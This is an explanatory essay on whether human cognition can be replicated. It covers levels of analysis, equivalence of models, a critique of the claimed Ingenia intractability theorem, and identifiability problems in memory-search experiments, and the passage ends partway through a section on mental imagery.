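# Can human cognition be understood well enough to replicate it, and how soon?

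## What it would mean to replicate a human mind

A surrogate human is an artificial system meant to stand in for a person, either by behaving as people do or by working internally as human minds do. Researchers have tried to build such systems, or parts of them, since the 1950s, when artificial intelligence and cognitive science (the study of thinking as a kind of information processing) began almost as one field. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist then at Berkeley, called the two fields siblings in an interview (*Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, notes published in 2016 by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop). His example was the Logic Theorist, arguably the first AI program, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote after thinking about how mathematicians find proofs. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic,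 and found a simpler proof than the book's for one of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

Newell and Simon had clearly reproduced something that mathematicians can do, but it is less clear that they had reproduced a mathematician's thinking. A program can produce valid proofs without any of the false starts a person makes, and it can make human-looking false starts for reasons unrelated to how people reason. People who talk about replicating the mind may have any of four aims, and evidence that someone has achieved one is often no evidence about the others.

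### Four targets

Adding 58 and 67 in one's head is a small piece of thinking that people do in different ways. Many people add the units first to get 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1, then add 5, 6 and 1 to get 12, which makes 125. Others start from the left, adding 58 and 60 to get 118, then adding 7 to get 125. Both methods take a moment, and people using the first sometimes forget to carry the 1 and answer 115.

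For an engineer who only wants a machine that can do what people can do, this problem is solved once the machine shows 125. A pocket calculator does this faster and more reliably than anyone. It is human-level at addition, meaning that it can do what people can do, by whatever means. But it is not a surrogate human, because nobody could use it to predict how a tired shop assistant would do on the same sum.

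A firm designing tills for tired shop assistants wants a system that gives the same answers as people, including mistakes such as 115 instead of 125, about as often and after about as long a pause. Such a system is human-like, meaning that it reproduces human behaviour, including errors and limits. The calculator could be made human-like by adding a second program. The chip would still work out 125 at once, but the program would use a table compiled from thousands of human sums to look up how often people drop a carry on similar problems. It would then subtract 10 from the answer in that share of cases and delay the reply for as long as people usually take. The modified calculator would behave like a person doing addition, but its errors would come from the second program, not from dropping a carry.

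To match the mechanism, the inner process that produces the behaviour, a program would have to actually lose the carry. It might hold the 1 in a small memory that fades, so that it answers 115 whenever the 1 fades before it adds the tens column, without anyone having programmed that mistake. Suppose people drop more carries when they also have to keep a telephone number in mind. The fading-memory program would do the same if it had to hold the number too, whereas the doctored calculator would keep making errors at its old rate until someone compiled a new table.

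Copying a particular person is harder still, because the general pattern may not fit any individual. If half a class adds from the right and half from the left, the average pattern of errors won't match any pupil's. A copy of one bookkeeper would have to add from the same side she does and make mistakes on the pairs of digits she never properly learned. A copy of her whole mind would also remember who taught her. Even an accurate copy might lack human-level ability, because a copy of someone who can't add would be unable to add too.

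These aims are easy to confuse. Around 2016, neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples) were approaching human scores at recognising objects and matching or beating them at simple video games. Press coverage often credited this to brain-like computation that could emulate human thought. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) replied that a network with a human score may still solve the problem differently from people. It argued that people learn by building causal models of the world, starting in infancy with an understanding that objects are solid and that other people have goals. The paper assessed the networks of its time, but the distinction between human-level performance and human-like thinking does not depend on that assessment.

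A system can also be human-like over a narrow range. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad grades systems by how much of a person they match. The lowest grade is for "toy" fragments of human ability. Above that are systems that can do everything a pen-pal could do in writing, then robots that can also do everything a person can do physically, and finally systems whose internal workings match a person's as well. An adding program is a toy fragment on this scale, however faithfully it reproduces the way people add.

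### Levels of analysis, and two kinds of equivalence

The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of how two systems can be the same in one respect and different in another. He argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires answering three questions: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical form it takes. Cognitive scientists call these levels of analysis. For the sum above, the answers are roughly as follows.

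| Level | Pocket calculator | Person adding in their head |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes, and why | The sum of two numbers, for the user's purposes | The sum of two numbers, for the person's own purposes |
| Procedure | Usually decimal digits, in one fixed order, with a carry that never gets lost | Decimal digits too, but from the right or from the left depending on the person, with a carry that sometimes gets lost |
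| Physical form | Transistors | Neurons |

Marr illustrated the "why", which is easy to overlook, by asking why addition is the right operation for a shop's cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition satisfies all these rules, and one can work this out without opening the machine.

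Marr's levels constrain one another only loosely. Many procedures give the same sum, and many materials can carry out the same procedure. For example, a child adding on paper from right to left may follow the same steps as a cash register's circuits. Other cognitive scientists, including Newell, John Anderson and Zenon Pylyshyn, proposed similar schemes, which *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) discusses alongside Marr's.

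Pylyshyn's version provides a test for models of the mind. Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind, Body, World* that two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure and run it on the same architecture, which here means the fixed set of basic operations and memory available to the procedure. Strong equivalence does not require the same physical form, so a silicon system could in principle be strongly equivalent to a person. Classical cognitive scientists assume this whenever they model thought on a computer.

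The ordinary calculator is weakly equivalent to a person who adds correctly. The doctored calculator is weakly equivalent to real people, if slips and pauses count as outputs. The fading-memory program may be strongly equivalent to them, but someone would still have to show that people lose carried digits in the same way.

Weak equivalence is also the standard behind the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Dawson describes a 1972 version that used PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, which influenced its replies. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and they told them apart no better than chance. This result doesn't show whether the three running values resemble anything that happens in a paranoid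 patient. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said that AI is to psychology as Disneyland is to physics. Green (1996), who examines the remark, finds it paradoxical that so many people who believe in inner mental processes accept a purely behavioural test of intelligence.

To get beyond matching outputs, researchers look for evidence of the procedure that produced them. Dawson lists three kinds: the intermediate steps on the way to an answer, the relative difficulty of different problems, and the errors. Newell and Simon's best-known study of intermediate steps used an arithmetic puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and the solver starts out knowing that D is 5. The last column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. One participant thought aloud for twenty minutes before solving the puzzle and produced 2,186 words.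 Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a graph of 238 states of knowledge ("R is odd" could be one of them), with links for each step forward and each retreat from a dead end. They then wrote a program of 14 if-then rules that accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the participant's graph.

Matching the transcript is much harder for a program than finding the right answer (526485 + 197485 = 723970), which a computer can do by trying digits until they fit. It also goes some way towards copying a particular person, and suggests how large that job is, since the program covered only twenty minutes of one person's thought about one puzzle and left at least a fifth of the graph unexplained. Newell and Simon also drew the rules from the same transcript that the program then had to match, so the fit is better evidence of how compactly 14 rules can summarise that session than of how well they would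 predict the next one.

Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, have recently provided evidence about which problems are harder than others. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens (word fragments) they produce as a measure of effort, much as they would time a person. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the two measures item by item on problems that ask for the likeliest explanation of some facts. Longer items took people longer to answer (the correlation between length and response time was 0.67), so the study removed the effect of length from both measures, and still reports that models' effort lines up with people's. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing how much reasoning a model may do leaves the match with human effort largely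 unchanged, and cautions that a token count is a coarse measure of computation.

When the same problems are hard for two systems, it is difficult to say how strongly this suggests that they use the same method. Almost any method of addition takes longer on ten-digit numbers than on two-digit ones, so even very different systems will take longer on some of the same sums. A match would be much stronger evidence if it involved problems that are hard for one method but easy for another.

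### Three routes

One way to build a surrogate human is to start from a theory of the mind. Researchers work out what human memory, attention and learning do, write the theory as a program, and test whether it behaves as people do. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which Lake and colleagues describe as both an AI algorithm and a model of human problem solving, is an example. This approach requires researchers to understand the mind before they can replicate it, but it lets them explain why the program does what it does. If the program errs where people do not, some part of the theory is wrong.

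Another approach is to collect records of what people have said, written or chosen, and train a flexible program to reproduce that behaviour. Researchers could train a network on a million human sums, including the mistakes, without knowing how people add. Alan Turing suggested a forerunner of this idea in 1950. He thought it would be easier to build a child-machine and educate it than to capture an adult mind in full, although he had in mind a machine that learned from rewards and punishments. The language models that some researchers now use in place of human participants were made largely in this way. With this approach, people may come to understand the mind only later, or not at all. Training rewards a match in behaviour, so a network might learn the human mechanism if having a fading memory turned out to be the easiest way to make a fading memory's mistakes. But it might equally learn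 something closer to the doctored calculator, and its builders could not tell which from its answers.

The third route, brain emulation, is to map a particular brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Of the three routes, only this one aims to replicate a particular person from the start. It does not require a theory of how that person performs a task such as arithmetic, but it does require knowing what neurons do, how they affect one another, and which details the copy can leave out.

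Brain emulation also assumes that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. David Chalmers calls this thesis computational sufficiency in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, and notes that it is widely held in cognitive science but controversial. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that some human abilities are beyond any computation. John Searle argued that even a computation that duplicated those abilities would not amount to a mind. Only Dreyfus and Penrose's objection bears on whether a surrogate human is possible, because a copy that did everything the bookkeeper does could stand in for her at work even if Searle was right.

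### Why the answer matters for dates

In 1974 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote that he treated explaining how people think and designing an intelligent machine as a single project. Lake and colleagues quote his reason, which was that neither field yet had theories good enough to be worth separating. Anyone who still holds this view should expect advanced AI to depend on progress in psychology and neuroscience, and to be far off if that progress is slow. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) lend the view some support in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, where they deny that anyone could replicate such a complex system without knowing how it works.

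People who reject the link between understanding the mind and building human-level AI often cite aeroplanes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their AI textbook that the Wright brothers and other pioneers got machines to fly after they gave up copying birds and turned to aerodynamics, which they studied with wind tunnels. If intelligence is like flight, engineers could build human-level AI without much more progress in the science of the mind, and a forecast for one would be little guide to the other.

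In his conversation with AI Impacts, Griffiths answered the aeroplane analogy by saying that jets and birds solve the same physical problem, and that minds and machines may likewise share an underlying problem. He named three possible sources of ideas for AI: neurons as computing units, the efficiency of people's strategies, and the structure of the problems people solve. These roughly match Marr's levels from the bottom up, and Griffiths thought the equivalent of aerodynamics would most likely be at the top, in abstract problems and their ideal solutions. If he was right, AI researchers need a little cognitive science, of the kind that explains why a till should add, but don't need to know how people carry the 1.

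Griffiths also described a loop in which AI supplies new tools for studying the mind, so capable machines might come before an understanding of human thought and then speed it up. A forecast is therefore hard to use unless we know which goal it refers to. Dietrich and colleagues report that Nils Nilsson's goal for the field was machines that can do every job people are paid to do. That goal concerns capability, and a machine could meet it without making human errors. A program that could take a person's place in a psychology experiment would have to behave like a human, and it might arrive much sooner or much later. Running a copy of a particular person's mind depends on brain scanning and on what neuroscientists learn about neurons, and it might be hardly any closer even if machines already did every paid job.

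## The claimed proof that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable

Training a program on records of human behaviour seems to require the least scientific progress of the three routes, because nobody has to explain the mind or scan a brain first. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues (2024) claim to have proved mathematically that it can't work in practice. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a program which behaves as people do could exist. But they argue that finding the program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and other resources. Anything engineers build in the next few decades would therefore be a "decoy", and faster computers would hardly bring a surrogate human closer.

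### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Adding two numbers on paper takes one step per column, so twice as many digits means twice as much work. Comparing every pair of names on a list of n names takes roughly n² steps. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Running times such as n² and n³, where n is raised to a fixed power, are called polynomial, and 2ⁿ is called exponential. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, these running times compare as follows:

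| Size of problem (n) | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 70 | 4.9 microseconds | 343 microseconds | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

For the last column, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but only with time or memory that grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger. A problem usually counts as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time.

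Nobody knows whether many important problems are tractable or intractable. Suppose n switches come with a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off", and we want to know whether any setting of the switches meets them all. This problem is called satisfiability, or SAT. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one that meets every condition may require trying a large share of the 2ⁿ possibilities. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that a fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Any problem with that property is called NP-hard.

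Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it, so calling one intractable relies on that belief. Even if the belief is true, NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast on every instance, but large families of instances may still be easy. For example, a fast method solves every SAT puzzle in which each condition mentions only two switches.

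To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction, which shows how anyone with a fast method for that problem could use it to quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction in their proof.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues call the new problem AI-by-Learning. In it, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to use the examples to find a program that responds to other situations as a person might. The problem's symbols are easier to follow with an example, which here is a program that answers text messages by choosing from 1,000 possible replies.

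| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of 0s and 1s | An incoming message and the conversation before it |
| n | The greatest length of that string | How much conversation the program must take into account |
| b, B | A behaviour, and the set of all possible behaviours | One reply, and the 1,000 replies available |
| B with subscript s | The behaviours people might display in situation s | The 10 replies that would be acceptable here |
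| 𝒟 | The distribution that the examples come from, meaning how often each pairing of situation and behaviour turns up | Real people's messages and replies |
| A | The procedure that picks a behaviour for each situation | The method for choosing a reply |
| L with subscript A | A program that carries out A | The code |
| K | The greatest length the program may have | The memory available |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat chance | Explained below |
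| δ(n) | The probability with which learning must produce such an A | Explained below |

Ingenia succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), she ends up with a program no longer than K whose procedure satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

where the vertical bars mean "the number of behaviours in". The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do, when the situation comes at random from 𝒟. The fraction on the right is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. With 10 acceptable replies out of 1,000, that is 1 per cent.

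The margin ε(n) can be very small, but it must be non-negligible, meaning that as n grows it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For situations 100 bits long, a margin of 1/n² is 0.0001. If random choice would give 100 acceptable replies in 10,000 messages, the program then needs only 101, or 1.01 per cent. A margin of 1/2ⁿ would be negligible. The same rule applies to δ(n). If it is 1/n, Ingenia's learning method may fail 99 times in 100 for situations of the same length.

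Her other conditions are just as generous. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. She may use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make her problem easier than the one real engineers face, because if the easier version is intractable, the real one should be at least as hard.

The scoring is also lenient because it considers only whether a person might give a reply, not how often people give it. A pocket calculator would get full marks for addition, since people do answer 125 to 58 + 67, and it would never have to make the human mistake of answering 115. AI-by-Learning therefore requires less than the human-like behaviour a firm designing tills would want, so a proof that even this is intractable would be a striking result.

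### From Perfect-vs-Chance to the Ingenia theorem

The known hard problem in the reduction comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Van Rooij and colleagues call it Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a size limit k and a source of examples, each a string of n bits labelled 0 or 1. The solver is also promised that either some efficient program of size k or less predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size, however slow, predicts it appreciably better than a coin toss. In the second case, the best possible score is 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With 100-bit strings and c at 0.1, the excess over one half is about one in ten quintillion.

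The task is to say which case holds. Perfection and coin-tossing are so far apart that this sounds easy, but Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its two labels as the only possible behaviours, and set K equal to k. Chance is now one half.
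3. Run the learning method many times on examples from the puzzle. Test each program it produces on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program beats a coin by a non-negligible margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If the puzzle is of the perfect kind, each run has at least a δ(n) probability of producing a program that beats the coin. With δ(n) at 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1 per cent. If the puzzle is of the chance kind, no program within the size limit can do noticeably better than the coin, except by luck that further testing would expose. (A million fresh examples are enough to distinguish a score of 51 per cent from one of 50.) The procedure takes polynomial time, so it would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, the supposed learning method cannot exist. The result that AI-by-Learning is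 intractable is called the Ingenia theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the claimed proof that any system engineers produce must fail at AI-by-Learning and go wrong in exponentially many situations, because engineers can only use procedures that finish in a reasonable time, or cut short ones that would not. They argue that the same is true of any substantial human capacity, such as language, reasoning or perception. Modelling the mind piece by piece would not help, they say, because engineers who could build the pieces and join them in polynomial time would have solved the intractable problem. They attribute the impression that some systems already seem human to undemanding tests.

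### Human behaviour as a special case

The symbol 𝒟 changes meaning partway through this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction the learning method gets its examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, which has no connection with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. A method might learn very well from human behaviour but be useless on Hirahara's puzzles, in which case it would not help in step 3 and there would be no contradiction.

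The reduction does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed for every distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, and the appendix to the proof describes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some of these functions are too hard to learn, at least if common cryptographic assumptions hold. Guerzhoy compares the argument to declaring a particular SAT puzzle intractable because SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether each of its conditions involves only two switches.

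Something is wrong with the proof, because it would apply equally to tasks that machines can learn. If the situations were photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the behaviours were the labels, the same proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. A defender could reply that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds the task of telling whether a greyscale picture has an average brightness above or below the midpoint. The proof would rule out learning this too, although a learner can master it from a few examples by adding up the pixels, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the picture.

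Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that sorting pictures is a narrow task, whereas human thought is open-ended, and they do say that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations. But their reduction does not rely on open-endedness. It uses just two behaviours, and brightness remains easy to learn however large the pictures get.

The text-message example also shows a problem with the definition of AI-by-Learning. Suppose that "OK" is an acceptable reply to one message in twenty. A program that ignores the message and always answers "OK" scores 5 per cent, five times the chance rate of 1 per cent, and Ingenia could find it by counting replies in her examples. So AI-by-Learning, as van Rooij and colleagues define it, is easy for any human activity in which some responses are much more common than others. The low bar was supposed to make the theorem stronger, but it makes the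 theorem false of the people it was meant to describe. It also makes the challenge they say existing systems cannot meet easy, since a language model that replied acceptably to a tenth of ordinary messages would score ten times the chance rate.

A program that always says "OK" is no surrogate human, so a useful proof would have to set a much higher bar and define it exactly. Guerzhoy argues that this requires a mathematical definition of "human-like", because nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to learning human behaviour without stating what human behaviour is. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; a record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that it matters that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is far too broad.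 It allows behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can learn to predict the output, and nobody has shown that people behave like that.

Some of what people do may be like that. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the common view that a person with pen and paper could in principle carry out any computation, including working through a cipher. Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof along these lines and finds it doubtful. People's working memory is small, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier job. If the steps are missing, or the cipher uses a secret key that never appears in the data, prediction may be impossible, but only because someone has withheld the relevant information. Computer code may also already exist for the algorithms that people do carry out by hand,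 and the learner's examples could include that code. Even if no learner could master some kinds of human behaviour, AI-by-Learning scores a program on its average over all situations, so a program could fail at every cipher and still pass by doing well at ordinary conversation.

Other theoretical work supports the view that how hard learning is depends on where the examples come from. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard theory of learning makes two worst-case demands on the learner, which must cope with every function in a class and with every distribution of examples. In 2025 they characterised the distributions of sequences that allow efficient prediction, based on how far the sequences can be compressed. Results of that kind are closer to what a theorem about surrogate humans would need, although someone would still have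 to find out whether human behaviour follows such a distribution.

Guerzhoy returned to the proof in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they appeal to. Critics variously argue that a task is uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable, that the models cannot represent what they would need to, or that attributing thought to them is a category error. The paper cites the Ingenia theorem as a case where stating an argument formally helped expose its flaws. Because this judgment comes from the same critic, it adds little independent support, but readers can check the objection themselves by substituting pictures for people in the proof.

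### What a learner assumes in advance

The series 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the one before, or with 14, if the gaps grow by 2 each time. Both answers fit the data, so anyone who chooses between them is relying on an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learning system has before seeing data that make it prefer some solutions to others. Lake and colleagues' claim that people understand from infancy that objects are solid is a claim about human inductive bias.

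Every learner needs a built-in bias. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning method can be expected to beat another if the problem could be anything at all. But for any particular problem that a computer can solve, a good method exists. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, and Guerzhoy attributes their success to a built-in bias that suits natural images. A blind search through all possible programs might never have found the same solutions.

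Guerzhoy argues that any repaired version of the Ingenia proof would have to deal with inductive bias, although the proof's error comes earlier. Showing that a search with no assumptions is hopeless would not be enough, because an engineer might start with assumptions that happen to fit people. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that machines can learn to be human-like, and the dispute leaves the matter open because nobody knows whether good enough assumptions exist or whether anyone will find them. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has a guarantee of success, and that recent progress is not enough to justify calling human-level AI "inevitable". But engineers often succeed without a guarantee, as they did with ImageNet.

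### What the size limit does

The difficulty in Hirahara's theorem comes from special cases. In his perfect cases, the label follows a simple rule. It is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in a hidden list of positions, and 0 otherwise. If the list is "first and third", the string 110 gets the label 1 and the string 101 gets the label 0.

Learning such a rule is easy, as Hirahara himself notes. Each example supplies one equation about the hidden list, and with enough examples a computer can quickly solve the equations by a standard method called Gaussian elimination. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether a rule that fits the examples can be written as a small program. A list drawn from 100 positions takes up to 100 bits to write out in full, but it may have a hidden pattern that allows a much shorter description, and it is hard to find out whether it does.

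Ingenia therefore struggles with these puzzles largely because of K, the limit on her program's length. If she had room to store the whole list, she could learn the rule in any of the perfect cases and predict every label. A little extra room would not be enough, since Hirahara's result holds even when programs may be somewhat longer than the limit. Van Rooij and colleagues say that an engineer who runs out of memory can buy more and use a larger K. Firms that train neural networks also do not start from the smallest size that could work. But the reduction holds K down to the size set by the puzzle, so it does not cover an engineer who raises the limit until the program fits.

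No one has yet proved that learning without a tight size limit is NP-hard, and Hirahara describes serious obstacles to a proof. Researchers can show that such learning is hard if certain cryptographic assumptions are true. This raises the earlier difficulty again, because someone would have to show that human behaviour resembles the output of a cipher.

### The routes the theorem would leave open

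Even a sound version of the theorem would show only that it is hard to guess a program from its outputs, which would not rule out brain emulation. Ingenia learns only from pairs of situations and behaviours, whereas someone copying a brain gets information from its physical structure. Emulation may still be impractical for other reasons.

The theorem would also matter less than van Rooij and colleagues suggest to engineers who want human-level ability and don't care whether the machine behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to both "human-like" and "human-level" systems, but in AI-by-Learning a machine scores only for doing what a person might do. It would score nothing for solving a problem by a method no human would think of. Such a machine might still do the job, and Nilsson's goal for the field was for machines to do every paid job.

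Building a mind from psychological theory is a less clear case. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, and they think the theorem helps explain why early researchers who tried to program human thought became discouraged. They would rather use computation to test theories on paper. For example, if a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, the theory needs changing, because people's brains evidently can do the real task. They expect this work to be slow and see no way of automating it.

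The theorem could limit theorists only to the extent that they work as Ingenia does. Since she may use any method, a psychologist who inferred a whole theory of the mind from observed behaviour, and then programmed it, would be solving AI-by-Learning by hand and would face the same limit. Psychologists who also draw on anatomy, brain recordings or the effects of injury have evidence that Ingenia lacks, so the limit on what she can learn does not apply to them.

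## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism behind it

The Ingenia theorem concerned limits on time, but even a psychologist with unlimited time and perfect records of behaviour could fail to find out how people think, because two programs that work differently can produce the same behaviour. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, which means the available data can't single out one of the proposed models. If two models predict the same answers at the same speeds in every condition of an experiment, running it on another million people won't show which one is right. Researchers need a different kind of measurement, or an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

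Psychologists have studied this problem most thoroughly in a task where people memorise a short list of digits, then take about half a second to check whether a given digit was on it.

### Searching a short list

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), Sternberg showed eight students a series of one to six digits. Two seconds later, they got a warning signal and a test digit, and pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. The students were almost always right, so Sternberg looked at how long they took. Their average time rose almost in a straight line with the number of digits in memory, at about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list for many trials, and each extra digit again added about 38 milliseconds. *The Sternberg Paradigm*, published in 2021, also reports a straight line, but a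 steeper one of about 51 milliseconds per item, whether people saw or heard the items.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. He also thought that they go through the whole list even after finding a match, because each extra digit added about as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". If people stopped at the match, each extra digit should add only half as much time to a "yes", since they would on average get about halfway through the list before answering. Sternberg pointed out that going through the whole list could save time if it were slow to check whether a comparison had found a match, because people could then check once at the end instead of after every digit.

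The obvious alternative is a parallel search, which compares the test digit with every remembered digit at once. Sternberg calculated the most that response times could rise with each added digit if the comparisons ran side by side without affecting one another. His students' times rose faster than that. But this ruled out only parallel searches in which each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it would alone. The table gives average times for three kinds of search, assuming a single comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average.

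| Digits in memory | One at a time | All at once, each at full speed | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 73 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 83 ms | 160 ms |

In both parallel columns, comparison times are assumed to be exponentially distributed, so an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been running. When four comparisons run at full speed, the first finishes after an average of 10 milliseconds (40 ÷ 4), the second after another 13 (40 ÷ 3), the third after another 20 and the last after another 40, for a total of 83.

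In the last column, the comparisons share a fixed capacity. While four are unfinished, each gets a quarter of the capacity and would take 160 milliseconds on average at that speed, so the first one finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds (160 ÷ 4). The remaining three then get a third each and would take another 120 milliseconds on average, so the next one finishes after another 40 (120 ÷ 3). The third and fourth also add 40 each, so the whole search takes 160 milliseconds on average, the same as a serial search. If the serial comparison times are also exponentially distributed, the two searches have the same distribution of response times and can't be distinguished by response times at all.

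James Townsend's *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) describes how psychologists came to realise this. In 1969 Richard Atkinson and two colleagues published a parallel model that produced the same straight line. In the early 1970s Townsend showed that each kind of model could produce the other's line, and by 1977 he and Dirk Vorberg had proved the equivalence for wide classes of models. He adds that the two kinds of machine still work differently, and that only their mathematical descriptions coincide, and only for a particular experiment. He complains that many psychologists kept treating a rising line as proof of serial search. A flat line would be much stronger evidence for parallel search than a rising line is for serial search, because a serial searcher could produce a flat line only by speeding up in exact proportion to the length of the list.

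### Breaking the tie

Townsend describes six methods that can distinguish serial from parallel search. In one, every item on the display is a target, and the person responds as soon as they find one. A serial searcher needs one comparison, which takes 40 milliseconds however many targets there are. If four comparisons run in parallel at full speed, the first finishes after 10 milliseconds. Experiments of this kind have mostly found that extra targets speed people up, which favours parallel search in those tasks. Without a speed-up, the result would have been less informative, because the first comparison in the table's fixed-capacity parallel search also takes 40 milliseconds to finish.

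Another way to tell serial from parallel search is to make individual items harder to check. If two items each take 30 milliseconds longer, a serial search takes 60 milliseconds longer because the delays add up, but a full-speed parallel search takes only 30 milliseconds longer because the delays overlap. Townsend later tried this on memory search, using lists of two nonsense words, some of which sounded like the test word and so took longer to reject. The average across his five participants looked serial, but only one of them showed the serial pattern throughout. One showed the parallel pattern throughout, and the other three changed from serial to parallel when they had to wait two seconds for the test word instead of 0.7.

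Even this method assumes that a harder word slows only its own comparison. If the comparisons share a fixed capacity, a harder word's comparison keeps its share for longer and delays the other comparison, and the total delay is again 60 milliseconds. The participants who seemed to make the comparisons one at a time might therefore have been making them at the same time with shared capacity.

*Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) also found that people search in different ways. Only some participants searched exhaustively, as Sternberg had inferred, and only when they also had to recall the list. Others stopped when they found a match, or responded as if they were searching in parallel with limited resources. Sternberg's original students did have to recall the list, and fifty years later he still defended serial exhaustive search, arguing that many of the apparent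 counterexamples came from experiments with different procedures. But if people differ this much on a half-second task, the question of whether memory search is serial or parallel may have no single answer.

### Pictures and descriptions in the head

Many people say that they answer a question such as "how many windows does your house have?" by looking at a picture in their mind. The textbook chapter *Theories of Mental Representation* sets out two main explanations. One is that thinking uses image-like representations that resemble perception. The other is that it uses abstract statements, called propositions, and the experience of seeing a picture is a by-product. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues tried to test which was right by having people memorise a map of an imaginary island and mentally scan from one landmark to another. Longer distances took longer to scan, as they would on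 a real picture.

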